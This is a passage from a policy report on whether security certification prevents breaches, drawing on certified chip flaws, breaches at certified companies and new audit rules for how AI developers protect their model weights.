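Infineon argued that the attack was new. Its *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that the German agency BSI had certified the function, and that nobody knew of a mathematical weakness or found one during certification. That is a fair defence as far as the attack goes, but the pattern in the keys was much easier to see than to exploit. *M* is divisible by 11, and 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Any power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, so every prime from the library does too, and so does the product of two such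 primes. Ordinary RSA keys leave all ten possible remainders about equally often, so the chance that ten of them would all leave 1 or 10 is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

A laboratory could have discovered that something was odd, though not that it was dangerous, by dividing ten public keys by 11. Nemec and colleagues started from this kind of oddity in keys exported from the devices and never saw the library's code. They add that Infineon supplied the library as compiled files, without source code, even for certification.

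Patel (2026), a former product evaluator at an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* that functional tests under Common Criteria follow a prescribed list, whereas for vulnerability analysis the method can prescribe only a process of searching, forming suspicions and testing them. No step requires the evaluator to look for oddities or to find a flaw that nobody has described. How hard evaluators look depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time left on the contract.

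The flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including around 800,000 Estonian identity cards, held by more than half the population. *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), from RIA, the country's information systems authority, reports that Estonia suspended the digital credentials on 760,000 cards in November 2017 and that about 330,000 had received a software update a month later. The update avoided the flawed function, so most people could keep their cards.

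Estonia might have acted earlier if it had been able to trace the chip. Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, and in June a memo from Austria warned all EU governments about two products that contained the flawed library. The memo named a company that had built on the chips but not Infineon, which had made them. Estonia learned only around the end of August that its own cards were vulnerable, as Janovsky and colleagues recount. Meanwhile, Infineon wrote a corrected function with help from the researchers and the German certifiers, and submitted it for certification. Janovsky and colleagues later traced the flaw through certification documents, linking 16 certificates to it directly and finding 119 more that referred to those 16.

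### Attacks the laboratories knew to look for

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a chip that holds a computer's keys and can vouch for the software the computer started with. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) showed that the time an STMicroelectronics TPM took to produce a signature varied slightly with secret numbers inside it. An attacker who timed enough signatures could calculate the signing key. Cryptographers had published attacks of this type in 1996, so the evaluators who certified the chip had over 20 years' warning.

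The researchers identified one vulnerable certificate. Janovsky and colleagues compared firmware versions and found six, which suggests that even specialists struggle to determine how far such a flaw extends. STMicroelectronics corrected the firmware in 2019.

Minerva, a related flaw from the same year, shows how a product can be insecure even when both it and a component it relies on have accurate certificates. A certified smartcard from Athena used a certified cryptographic library that offered a fast version and a secure version of the same calculation. Only the secure version hid its timing and power use. The library's documents described the difference, but the card's programmers probably used the fast version by mistake.

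In the EUCLEAK attack, researchers at the company NinjaLab recovered a key from an Infineon chip by recording the faint electromagnetic signals it gives off while calculating a signature. The attack worked because the time taken by one step of the calculation depended on a secret value. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists as affected the YubiKey 5, a widely used login device, and the YubiHSM 2, a small key-storage module, both with older firmware. The attacker needs the device in hand and expensive equipment. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack, so other skilled teams can carry it out too.

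Checking for such signals is a standard part of smartcard evaluation, yet about 80 evaluations missed the flaw. If each had even a 10% chance of catching it, independent of the others, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. So either each evaluation's chance was far lower than 10%, or the evaluations mostly repeated one another.

They probably did repeat one another. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, explains that a card maker who builds on a certified chip need only prove that it uses the chip as instructed, and nobody has to examine the chip again. Eighty certificates could therefore represent only a few examinations of the faulty step. The German and Dutch schemes try to limit this by requiring a new review of the oldest part every 18 months. Even so, 23% of the German products in the study relied on a certificate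 older than that, compared with 1% of the Dutch ones.

### Taiwan's citizen cards and the USB drives

Taiwan issues smartcards that let citizens sign documents and deal with the government online. Between about 2006 and 2011 it used a certified card whose chip sometimes repeated a pattern such as 001001001 instead of producing random numbers, so different cards could end up with the same secret prime. Anyone can find a shared prime by comparing two public keys, just as you can find that 77 and 91 are both divisible by 7. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* reports that researchers broke 184 keys out of more than two million. One prime appeared in 46 of the broken keys.

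SmartFacts, the researchers' website, explains how two certificates failed to prevent this. The laboratory that evaluated the chip had apparently tested only a few samples in a narrow range of conditions, and there is no sign that anyone assessed the generator's design. The Common Criteria report stated that whoever wrote the card's software "shall" process the chip's raw output before using it, but the chip kept its certificate even if they didn't. The card's FIPS certificate was valid only when the software ran checks on the generator, but the software could also run without them. The authority that issued the cards estimated that about 10,000 went into use with the checks off because of human error.

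The FIPS certificate for the card therefore remained accurate, but it did not apply to those 10,000 cards. At first, the authority replaced only the cards that shared a prime. It later set out to trace the rest of the batch through 408 registration offices.

The certificates for the USB drives covered the wrong part. Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim sold encrypted drives with FIPS 140-2 Level 2 validation. A program on the user's PC checked the password and then sent the drive a signal to unlock. The German security firm SySS found that this signal was always the same, whatever the password, so a small program could open any of the drives by sending it. NIST first said that the fault seemed to lie in the PC program, not in the module it had validated. Kingston recalled its drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued new software. Banks had earlier met the same problem with the IBM 4758, whose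 uncertified software released keys that its certified hardware protected.

### Evidence that evaluation works

The certified chips were still hard to break. Google's Titan security key was the other case that sec-certs matched to smartcards, and the researchers who attacked it wrote that attacking such a chip from outside is usually very hard. They first used public certification reports to find smartcards with similar chips that they could program themselves, and practised on those. The EUCLEAK researchers also needed a programmable card to practise on.

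Devices without a certified chip can be much easier to attack. In 2020 the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken extracted the secrets from two popular Trezor wallets, which kept them on an ordinary microcontroller. The attack required 15 minutes with the device and a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment. This compares a few products, and secure chips are also designed to protect secrets, unlike ordinary ones. But some of that design is a response to certification. Janovsky and colleagues note in their follow-up study that makers sometimes meet the requirements by adding safeguards that their uncertified products lack.

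Evaluation can also catch flaws before anyone buys the product. Patel describes connecting to a device that supposedly supports 12 encryption methods and finding only nine, or presenting a deliberately broken proof of identity, which the device accepts. Testing then stops until the vendor either changes the product, which makes it safer, or only corrects the claim. Patel writes from experience at one laboratory and gives no figures for how often vendors do either.

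The US government did not have such figures either. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reviewed the National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs Common Criteria in the United States. GAO accepted that the programme could bring benefits, including independent testing and the discovery of flaws that vendors then fixed, but the partnership had not measured how effective its evaluations were. GAO recommended that the partnership consider collecting figures on the flaws that evaluators found and vendors fixed. This would have taken little extra work, since the laboratories already recorded their findings, and the figures would have made it possible to tell strict laboratories from lenient ones.

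### Why the counts mislead

A public database of flaws records certification's failures but almost none of its successes, because a flaw that an evaluator catches before release is not listed, while one that the evaluator misses may be.

Researchers also choose what to study, and a certified chip in millions of passports is an attractive target because breaking it makes a better paper than breaking a cheap gadget. The documents published during certification also help them by describing the product. Researchers may never find the flaws in obscure products, and a company that finds one in its own uncertified product can fix it quietly.

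Suppose a certified product has 40 hidden flaws and a similar uncertified one has 100. Researchers find 30% of the flaws in the certified product, and all 12 reach the database. They find 10% of the flaws in the uncertified product, and half of those, or five, reach the database. The certified product then has more than twice as many flaws in the database, although it has fewer than half as many in total.

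The correlation table gives weak evidence that something like this happens. Products whose makers had better procedures for handling reported flaws had slightly more flaws on record. Good procedures probably lead to more flaws being published, and are unlikely to create them.

The totals also depend on the unit counted. ROCA was one flaw in one library, but it can be counted as 16 certificates, 135 if certificates that refer to those are included, or tens of millions of devices. Sec-certs also counts flaws in parts of a product that the certificate excluded. The evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that nobody could connect a malicious device to its local network. A flaw in how that camera handled network traffic would count against the certificate, though the laboratory was not required to look for it. Buyers would probably agree with counting it, since a camera that is safe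 only on a harmless network is of little use to them.

Because sec-certs compares certified products with one another, not with a matching group of uncertified products, it cannot show whether certification as a whole reduces flaws. The individual cases can't show this either. Researchers chose them because something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence of how evaluations fail than of how often they fail.

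### The chips that guard model weights

AI developers depend on the same types of component. They encrypt stored weights with keys that they can keep in hardware security modules, which are larger devices of the same kind as the YubiHSM 2. They increasingly rely on confidential-computing processors, which support attestation and keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs.

Key-storage modules have a fairly encouraging record against physical theft, but a less encouraging one against mathematical and timing flaws. EUCLEAK requires someone to take the device and spend time with it, which is difficult in a guarded data centre, whereas ROCA required only a public key. If a developer had protected the key to its weights with a flawed RSA key, an intruder who had copied the encrypted file could have kept it until someone published the attack. Replacing the module afterwards would not have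 helped, because the intruder would already have had the file and the means to open it. Developers therefore have a reason to restrict copying even of encrypted weights.

The SL5 standard's requirement for two encryption devices from different suppliers is a sensible response to this kind of failure. Nemec and colleagues likewise recommend generating keys with two or more independent implementations. But two suppliers may buy the same chip. Janovsky and colleagues found that about a dozen chips support more than 10% of all products certified under Common Criteria, and that 77 products relied directly or indirectly on a single Infineon chip with the ROCA library. An evaluator would have to ask which chip and library each device contains, and the supplier may not want to disclose them.

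The smartcard record is probably too optimistic a guide to confidential-computing processors. A smartcard performs a few fixed tasks, and laboratories have spent decades attacking similar cards. A server processor is far more complicated and runs whatever its owner loads, perhaps next to an attacker's program. TPM-Fail extracted signing keys by timing alone, and a similar flaw in a confidential-computing processor would undermine attestation. Makers of these processors generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist, and a certificate with the same exclusion would have the same weakness as the old lock standards.

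Some flaws will turn up after the developer has installed the chips, so it matters whether the chips can be fixed in place. Estonia could fix its cards with a software update, but many other owners could not, because the faulty library was in read-only memory. A developer with thousands of such chips in a cluster would have to replace them all or run its models on hardware with a published flaw.

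## What happened to certified organisations

Protecting weights depends on staff, buildings and habits as well as chips, so certified companies are a closer precedent than certified products. There is less evidence about companies, because they often keep breaches quiet and no public register shows which victims held certificates. The longest record comes from the card payment industry.

### Heartland and Target

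Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest payments processor in the United States, passed its required annual on-site PCI DSS assessment in April 2008, according to Electronic Payments International. On 20 January 2009 it announced that it had found malicious software in its processing system. The thieves had taken more than 130 million card numbers. US prosecutors later said the first break-in was into Heartland's corporate network, in December 2007. The intruders were therefore probably inside the company when it passed the assessment, though they may not yet have reached the payment system.

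For several weeks Visa kept Heartland on its public list of compliant companies, marked as under review. In March it removed Heartland "based on compromise event findings", according to CU Times' *Visa Pulls Heartland From Security Standard Compliant List* (2009). Visa also removed RBS WorldPay, a processor that had lost the details of 1.5 million prepaid cardholders. Finextra's *Visa pulls Heartland and RBS WorldPay from PCI DSS compliance list* reports that thieves probably used those details to take about $9 million from cash machines.

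An analyst quoted in iTnews' *Heartland, RBS WorldPay no longer PCI compliant* said that removing Heartland from Visa's list was almost like telling all its customers to leave. But Visa let Heartland keep processing payments on probation, and Heartland returned to the list on 4 May after a new assessment (Dissent, *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List*, 2009). The heavier penalty was financial. In January 2010 Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the Visa cards (Visa, *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*, 2010).

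The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter its network, installed malicious software on its tills and took 40 million card numbers in under three weeks. Target later told investors that an independent assessor had found the card-handling part of its network compliant that autumn, but that an investigator working for the card companies claimed it was not compliant at the time of the breach.

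The assessor and the investigator could both have been right, because something may have changed in the two months between the dates of their findings. The investigator also knew how the thieves had got in, and so where to look.

### The claim that no compliant company is ever breached

In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon, which investigates card thefts and also sells compliance assessments, said the same in 2015 about ten years of its own cases. The claim depends on Visa's rule that anyone who handles card data must "maintain compliance" with every requirement at all times. A company that passes an assessment in April is therefore non-compliant if it stops meeting any requirement in May.

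Rich Mogull, a security consultant quoted by SC Magazine after Visa removed the two processors, thought the pattern showed the certification process was flawed. He didn't expect certification to make a company immune, but said that "decertifying all these companies seems disingenuous".

The rule makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements, and on any given day a company has a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The company meets all 200 on only 13% of days. An investigator who looks hard enough at this fairly careful company will usually find a lapse, whether or not it had anything to do with the theft.

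To learn anything from the breached companies, we have to compare them with companies that had not been breached. Verizon's 2015 report found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing, and its 2020 report put the figure at 27.9%. If breached companies were no different from these, the chance that ten in a row would all be non-compliant would be 0.714¹⁰, or about 3%. Over ten years of cases, that chance would be negligible.

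That is strong evidence that full compliance protects companies only if investigators judged breached companies by the same standard that assessors apply on a routine visit. Investigators had more time and already knew one way in. The card companies also had money at stake, since a finding of non-compliance helps to put the losses on the breached company.

A fairer test would give a second assessor the records of breached companies and of similar unbreached ones, without revealing which were which. A certifier of weight protection could also commit to publishing, after any theft, whether the weakness that the thieves exploited existed on the day of the assessment, arose later or lay outside the requirements. If it existed that day, the assessor is at fault. If it arose later, checks need to be more frequent, and if it lay outside the requirements, they need to be rewritten. Declaring the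 company non-compliant doesn't distinguish these cases.

### The stolen Microsoft key

The nearest precedent for a state stealing model weights is the theft of a single cryptographic key from Microsoft. In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began using the key to read the email of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and many others. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. It was published by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private security experts that investigated major incidents.

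The group had a signing key, which Microsoft used to sign tokens. A token is a digital pass that shows a user has logged in, so anyone with the key can make a pass in someone else's name. Several failures made this one so powerful:

1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer email accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021.
2. It replaced such keys by hand. In 2021, after a replacement led to a major outage, it stopped replacing them. No alarm warned staff about old keys, so this one kept working.
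3. At some unknown time, the group obtained a copy.
4. The key should have opened only consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that told them apart, so the key opened business and government mailboxes too.

The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

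The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a more expensive licence that included logs of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert. The British victims had no such logs. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including that the attackers used a quantum computer or that an insider copied the key as it was created. Nine months later it still could not show how or when the attackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence of any such file containing the key, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

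Microsoft's cloud services held FedRAMP authorisations and ISO 27001 certificates, and accounting firms had written SOC 2 reports on them. The Board found that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". An assessor could therefore have checked every requirement honestly and still passed a company that had stopped replacing its most powerful keys. The boundary of the assessment may also have mattered, since an assessor examining government email would have had little obvious reason to inspect a consumer login system.

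The missing protections were among the practices the Board recommended, each of which was already in use at one or more of the major American cloud companies. Google, for example, gave many of its tokens a unique number and recorded it in a database, so a forged token would match no record. Replacing keys automatically every month would have made a key stolen in 2021 useless long before 2023. Amazon, Google and Oracle held similar authorisations to Microsoft's, so a customer could not have told from them which company had these protections. However, the Board learned about the rivals' practices largely from the rivals themselves, who had an interest in looking better than Microsoft.

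The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture, which is hard to capture in a list of controls. It recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorisations and convene experts for special reviews in high-impact cases. It also wanted CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to check each year which of the recommended practices each major provider used, and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, so a theft of weights might never receive a public investigation of this kind.

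Theft of model weights should be easier to prevent than theft of a signing key, but harder to discover and remedy afterwards. A key of this type fits in about two kilobytes. Weights that fill two terabytes are a billion times larger, so a cap on outgoing data could stop them but not a key. Microsoft could cancel the key once it knew of the theft, but it found out only because the group used the key on Microsoft's own systems, where a customer's logs recorded it. Stolen weights cannot be cancelled, and their use would leave no such trace. The developer would have to catch the theft as it happened or find it in old records, and Microsoft no longer had the records it needed. The Board recommended keeping logs of access to such keys for at least two years after the key expires. Weights do not expire, so a developer would have to keep its logs for as long as the model was worth stealing.

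### Do the Cyber Essentials controls work?

Cyber Essentials, the British scheme built on five basic controls, is the best-studied certificate for whole organisations. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, assessed the controls in a project based at Lancaster University and sponsored by the British government. The researchers drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public database over two years, and examined four small businesses: a finance firm, a specialist scientific firm, a web developer and a hotel business.

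The researchers reviewed each network's design and settings and interviewed staff to see which flaws applied. They did this rather than attack the networks because the businesses could not risk disruption. Two researchers then judged independently whether the five controls would stop an attacker from using each flaw. Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one business. The controls fully dealt with 95 of these (69%), partly dealt with 40 (29%) and failed against two.

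British officials often say that the controls protect against up to 99% of the flaws that attackers can exploit from the internet. That figure is close to the sum of the full and partial results here. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the business would remain exposed until the software's maker released a fix. An attacker who knew of the flaw before the maker did could exploit it during that time.

The study also assumed that the businesses followed the guidelines almost perfectly, so it tested the controls but not whether certified organisations have them. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis at the University of Strathclyde, examined whether they do. It drew on a survey of large organisations, an interview with a former assessor and a review of every relevant question in the standard assessment and every test in the Plus version. It concluded that neither version could serve as independent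 assurance, and noted that some British organisations had suffered high-profile attacks while certified.

### What certified companies report

The British government also paid for an evaluation of the whole scheme. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that were or had been certified and 516 that never had been. Of the certified group, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. The evaluation relied on such opinions and did not measure successful attacks, because these are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them.

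The companies that certify organisations passed the survey on to their clients, so the sample was not random. Pye Tait Consulting also could not match the certified group with similar uncertified organisations, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations it telephoned took part. Few respondents could report any results. Among 315 users who answered a question about attacks through their suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage that risk, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell.

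In the survey, users rated from 1 to 10 how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Pye Tait Consulting warns that users may have overstated this. But if the ratings are even roughly right, most of the protection in certified companies would have existed without the certificate.

### The insurance figures

Claims on cyber insurance come closer to measuring harm. Officials have published a striking series of figures for how much less often certified organisations claim:

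| Source | Reduction in claims | Certified organisations' claims, as a share of the others' |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) | 60% (smaller businesses) | 40% |
| The NCSC's 2023 review, as Pye Tait Consulting cite it | 80% | 20% |
| NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) | 92% | 8% |

The 2023 figure compares organisations with the same insurance policy, which is better than comparing two arbitrary groups of organisations. But the NCSC promotes the scheme, and IASME, the company that runs it, also publishes the 92% figure. None of these publications gives the number of claims along with the percentage.

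That number matters because a few claims can change the percentage substantially. If 1,000 uncertified companies make 25 claims and 1,000 certified companies make two, the reduction is 92%. With three more claims from the certified companies it would be 80%, and with eight more it would be 60%. A difference of eight claims could therefore account for the whole official series. Either the claim counts are small or the groups being compared changed, because the five controls did not become five times as effective in two years.

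In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) cited the 92% figure but said the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year. There were 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, so matching them with incident reports could produce a much better estimate.

### Careful companies get certificates

Even a large, accurately measured difference in claims would not show that certification caused it. Suppose that careful companies have a 2% chance of a breach each year and careless ones 6%, whether or not they are certified. Suppose also that careful companies are more likely to apply, so they make up 80% of certified companies but only 30% of uncertified ones.

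| Per 1,000 companies | Careful | Careless | Breaches among the careful | Breaches among the careless | Total breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800 | 200 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Uncertified | 300 | 700 | 6 | 42 | 48 |

Certified companies have 42% fewer breaches, but certification does not cause the difference. An insurer could still use certification to set prices, because certified companies are less likely to claim. A government that required every company to get certified would not reduce breaches.

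Now suppose the certificate does help, by halving breaches among careless companies that hold it. Certified companies then have 22 breaches per 1,000 instead of 28, a fall of 21%. But they have 54% fewer breaches than uncertified companies, so the simple comparison makes the benefit look more than twice as large as it is.

Selection can only explain a gap up to a certain size, though. If careful companies have a breach rate of 2% and careless ones 6%, the largest gap it can create is 67%, when every certified company is careful and every uncertified one careless. To produce a 92% gap, careless companies would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones, which seems a lot for companies that bought the same policy. If the 92% figure is sound, the controls probably account for part of the gap.

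Companies that were required to certify would provide better evidence. The wealth manager St James's Place requires the firms in its network to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports around 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. Careful firms could not select themselves into that group. But the figure is the company's own, it appears in a publication by the scheme's operator, and other things may have changed at the same time. Government contracts could provide similar evidence, since 35% of the users Pye Tait Consulting surveyed said a contract requirement was their main reason for first joining. An insurer could check whether companies that joined for this reason also claim less often.

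Allocating certification by lottery would be better still. IASME reports that a funded programme took 311 small and vulnerable organisations through Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. If such a programme had more applicants than places, it could choose among them at random and compare the two groups' breach rates a year later. It would need to be larger, with about 940 organisations in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the breach rate from 4.8% to 2.4%. A government that wants tens of thousands of companies to join could afford this, and it would test whether certification reduces breaches, which is still an open question after more than a decade of the scheme.

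### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is older and far more international, but there seems to be no good published comparison of breach rates between companies with and without it. Research has concentrated on why companies adopt the standard and how it affects their business. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, for example, studied 111 announcements and found that share prices rose by more than the market would predict. Investors may have expected certified companies to have fewer breaches, or to win more customers who insist on a certificate.

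PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* makes its claim in its title, but PECB earns money from certification. The claim would be weak evidence even from a neutral source. If 5% of large companies were certified and certification had no effect, there would still be a 60% chance that none of the ten largest breaches involved a certified company.

The British survey included 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. With so few organisations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 55%. Still, ISO 27001 lets companies choose their own measures, and many holders had apparently not chosen some basic ones. AI developers that cite ISO 27001 may have all five controls and much more, but the certificate alone does not show that they do.

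### Which attackers the evidence concerns

The favourable evidence is mostly about the weakest attackers. The NCSC compares the attacks that Cyber Essentials addresses to a thief checking whether a front door is unlocked. Such and colleagues considered only attackers who work remotely with widely available tools, and left out insiders, phishing and targeted campaigns. Insurance claims also come mainly from ordinary crime, because a spy who quietly copies files gives the victim nothing to claim for.

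| Evidence | Attacker | Nearest RAND level (a rough match) |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster study of Cyber Essentials | Anyone using ready-made tools over the internet | SL1 to SL2 |
| Insurance claims | Mostly ordinary criminals | SL1 to SL2 |
| Heartland and Target | Organised criminal groups | SL3 |
| Microsoft's signing key | A group linked to a state | SL4 |

All the cases at the higher levels are successful attacks, partly because nobody publishes a review of a failed one. They do not prove that certification is useless against such attackers, because states also exploit basic weaknesses when they find them. Microsoft believes that the group that later used its signing key entered its corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer at a company it had just bought. The laptop was already compromised when Microsoft connected it. In a separate intrusion that Microsoft disclosed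 in January 2024, Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account with no second login step, then reached some of Microsoft's source code. Applying basic controls to every account and laptop would have made both operations harder.

If the methods behind ordinary breaches fail, a state can try more expensive ones, so we cannot predict from a fall in ordinary breaches how much a certificate would reduce targeted theft.

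Experience with AI developers will not provide the answer soon either. Suppose certification halves a developer's chance of losing its weights, from 10% a year to 5%, and that five developers are certified and five are not. After five years, the expected number of thefts is 1.25 in the certified group and 2.5 in the uncertified group. Even if every theft becomes known, there is about a one-in-three chance that the certified group will have had at least as many thefts as the uncertified group.

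## Rules and proposals for checking how AI developers protect weights

Lawmakers have acted before there is evidence that certification prevents thefts. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year. The law comes closer than any other in the US to mandatory certification of weight protection, but the auditor's task is much narrower than a certifier's would be.

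### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. One of its ten topics is how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against tampering and theft by insiders or outsiders.

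This wording covers the research clusters that the companies' commercial certificates do not mention. It is less clear whether it covers models already on sale. "Unreleased model weights" probably means weights that the developer has not published, which would include the weights of models offered through a paid service. But a developer could argue that it means only the weights of models it has not yet launched.

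From the same date, the developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with this part of the act. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report also describes the auditor's methods, and the lead auditor signs it.

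The auditor checks whether the developer did what the act requires and what it committed to in its own framework. The auditor does not have to say which attackers the weights are safe from, or try to steal them. The act does not set a security level or a minimum list of controls. It does require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so their frameworks could come to include a future standard for weight protection. However, a developer can describe its approach to a standard without meeting it.

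An audit of this kind is more likely to fault a developer that makes precise promises. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that every copy of the weights will have two approvals. The auditor samples 200 copies and finds three with only one approval. A second developer promises "access controls appropriate to the risk" and lets any of 400 employees, acting alone, copy the weights. The auditor may report a deviation only at the first company, even though the weights are easier to steal at the second. The act also fines developers that break their own frameworks, so the first company's lawyers have a reason to suggest vaguer wording. Publication somewhat discourages vague wording, because customers can compare frameworks and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

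The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules ban the most direct ways of buying a good report, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has the incentive to be lenient that Ross Anderson described among security laboratories. The act does not create a licence for auditors, an official list of them or a penalty for missing something, and it does not require anyone to recheck their work.

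The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of these models. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because traditional auditors may lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. This would help developers find problems early, but they could also use trial audits to find the most lenient firm.

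Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact information if disclosing it would endanger its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too. A developer has most reason to redact the detailed findings on weight protection, so only the developer and the auditor may ever read them.

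Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these duties, and the fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day, so a published report of a deviation would probably hurt it more than the fine would.

The act also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a foreign agency had copied its weights a year earlier would not have to report the theft on that ground if no one was known to have been killed or injured. Illinois may therefore never collect the data needed to tell whether audited developers lose their weights less often.

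### California, New York, Europe and the Pentagon

Illinois based its framework on California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53's required topics include the same "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version as using the same core template. Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues disagree about New York's thresholds, but the difference affects only companies close to them.

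Neither California's law nor New York's requires an audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they decide how to use them. Both laws rely on self-attestation for weight protection.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies know most about the technology, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Self-attestation has a poor record where nobody checked it, as the Pentagon found with its contractors, so the case for California's approach depends heavily on how soon the state can check what companies claim.

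The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. A company that signs the code sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The company then adopts the measures listed in the code, or others that achieve the same objectives. One listed measure is a register of every device and location that holds the weights, which would help an inspector find the forgotten copies that RAND worried about.

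The code leaves the decision about state attackers largely to the developer and does not require signatories to have a certificate. The European Commission supervises compliance and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the duty in the AI Act also applies to companies that do not sign.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires, expressly including model weights, and to put the requirements into contracts. The framework must address insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, but the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments seven months later. The act binds a developer only through a defence contract,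 and it covers the models the Pentagon acquires, so a developer's unreleased research models could fall outside it.

Other federal measures are voluntary. Latham & Watkins reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge leaves open what the auditors or evaluators will examine.

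### What developers promise

The leading developers had written safety frameworks before any state required them. These contain their main promises about weights:

- Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to stop well-resourced criminals and most other attackers short of states. It includes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and approval by two people for sensitive access. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.
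- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties security to what a model can do, and recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4. It presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's restraint does little if others let similar weights escape.
- OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability level. Its list of controls includes regular validation by third-party auditors.

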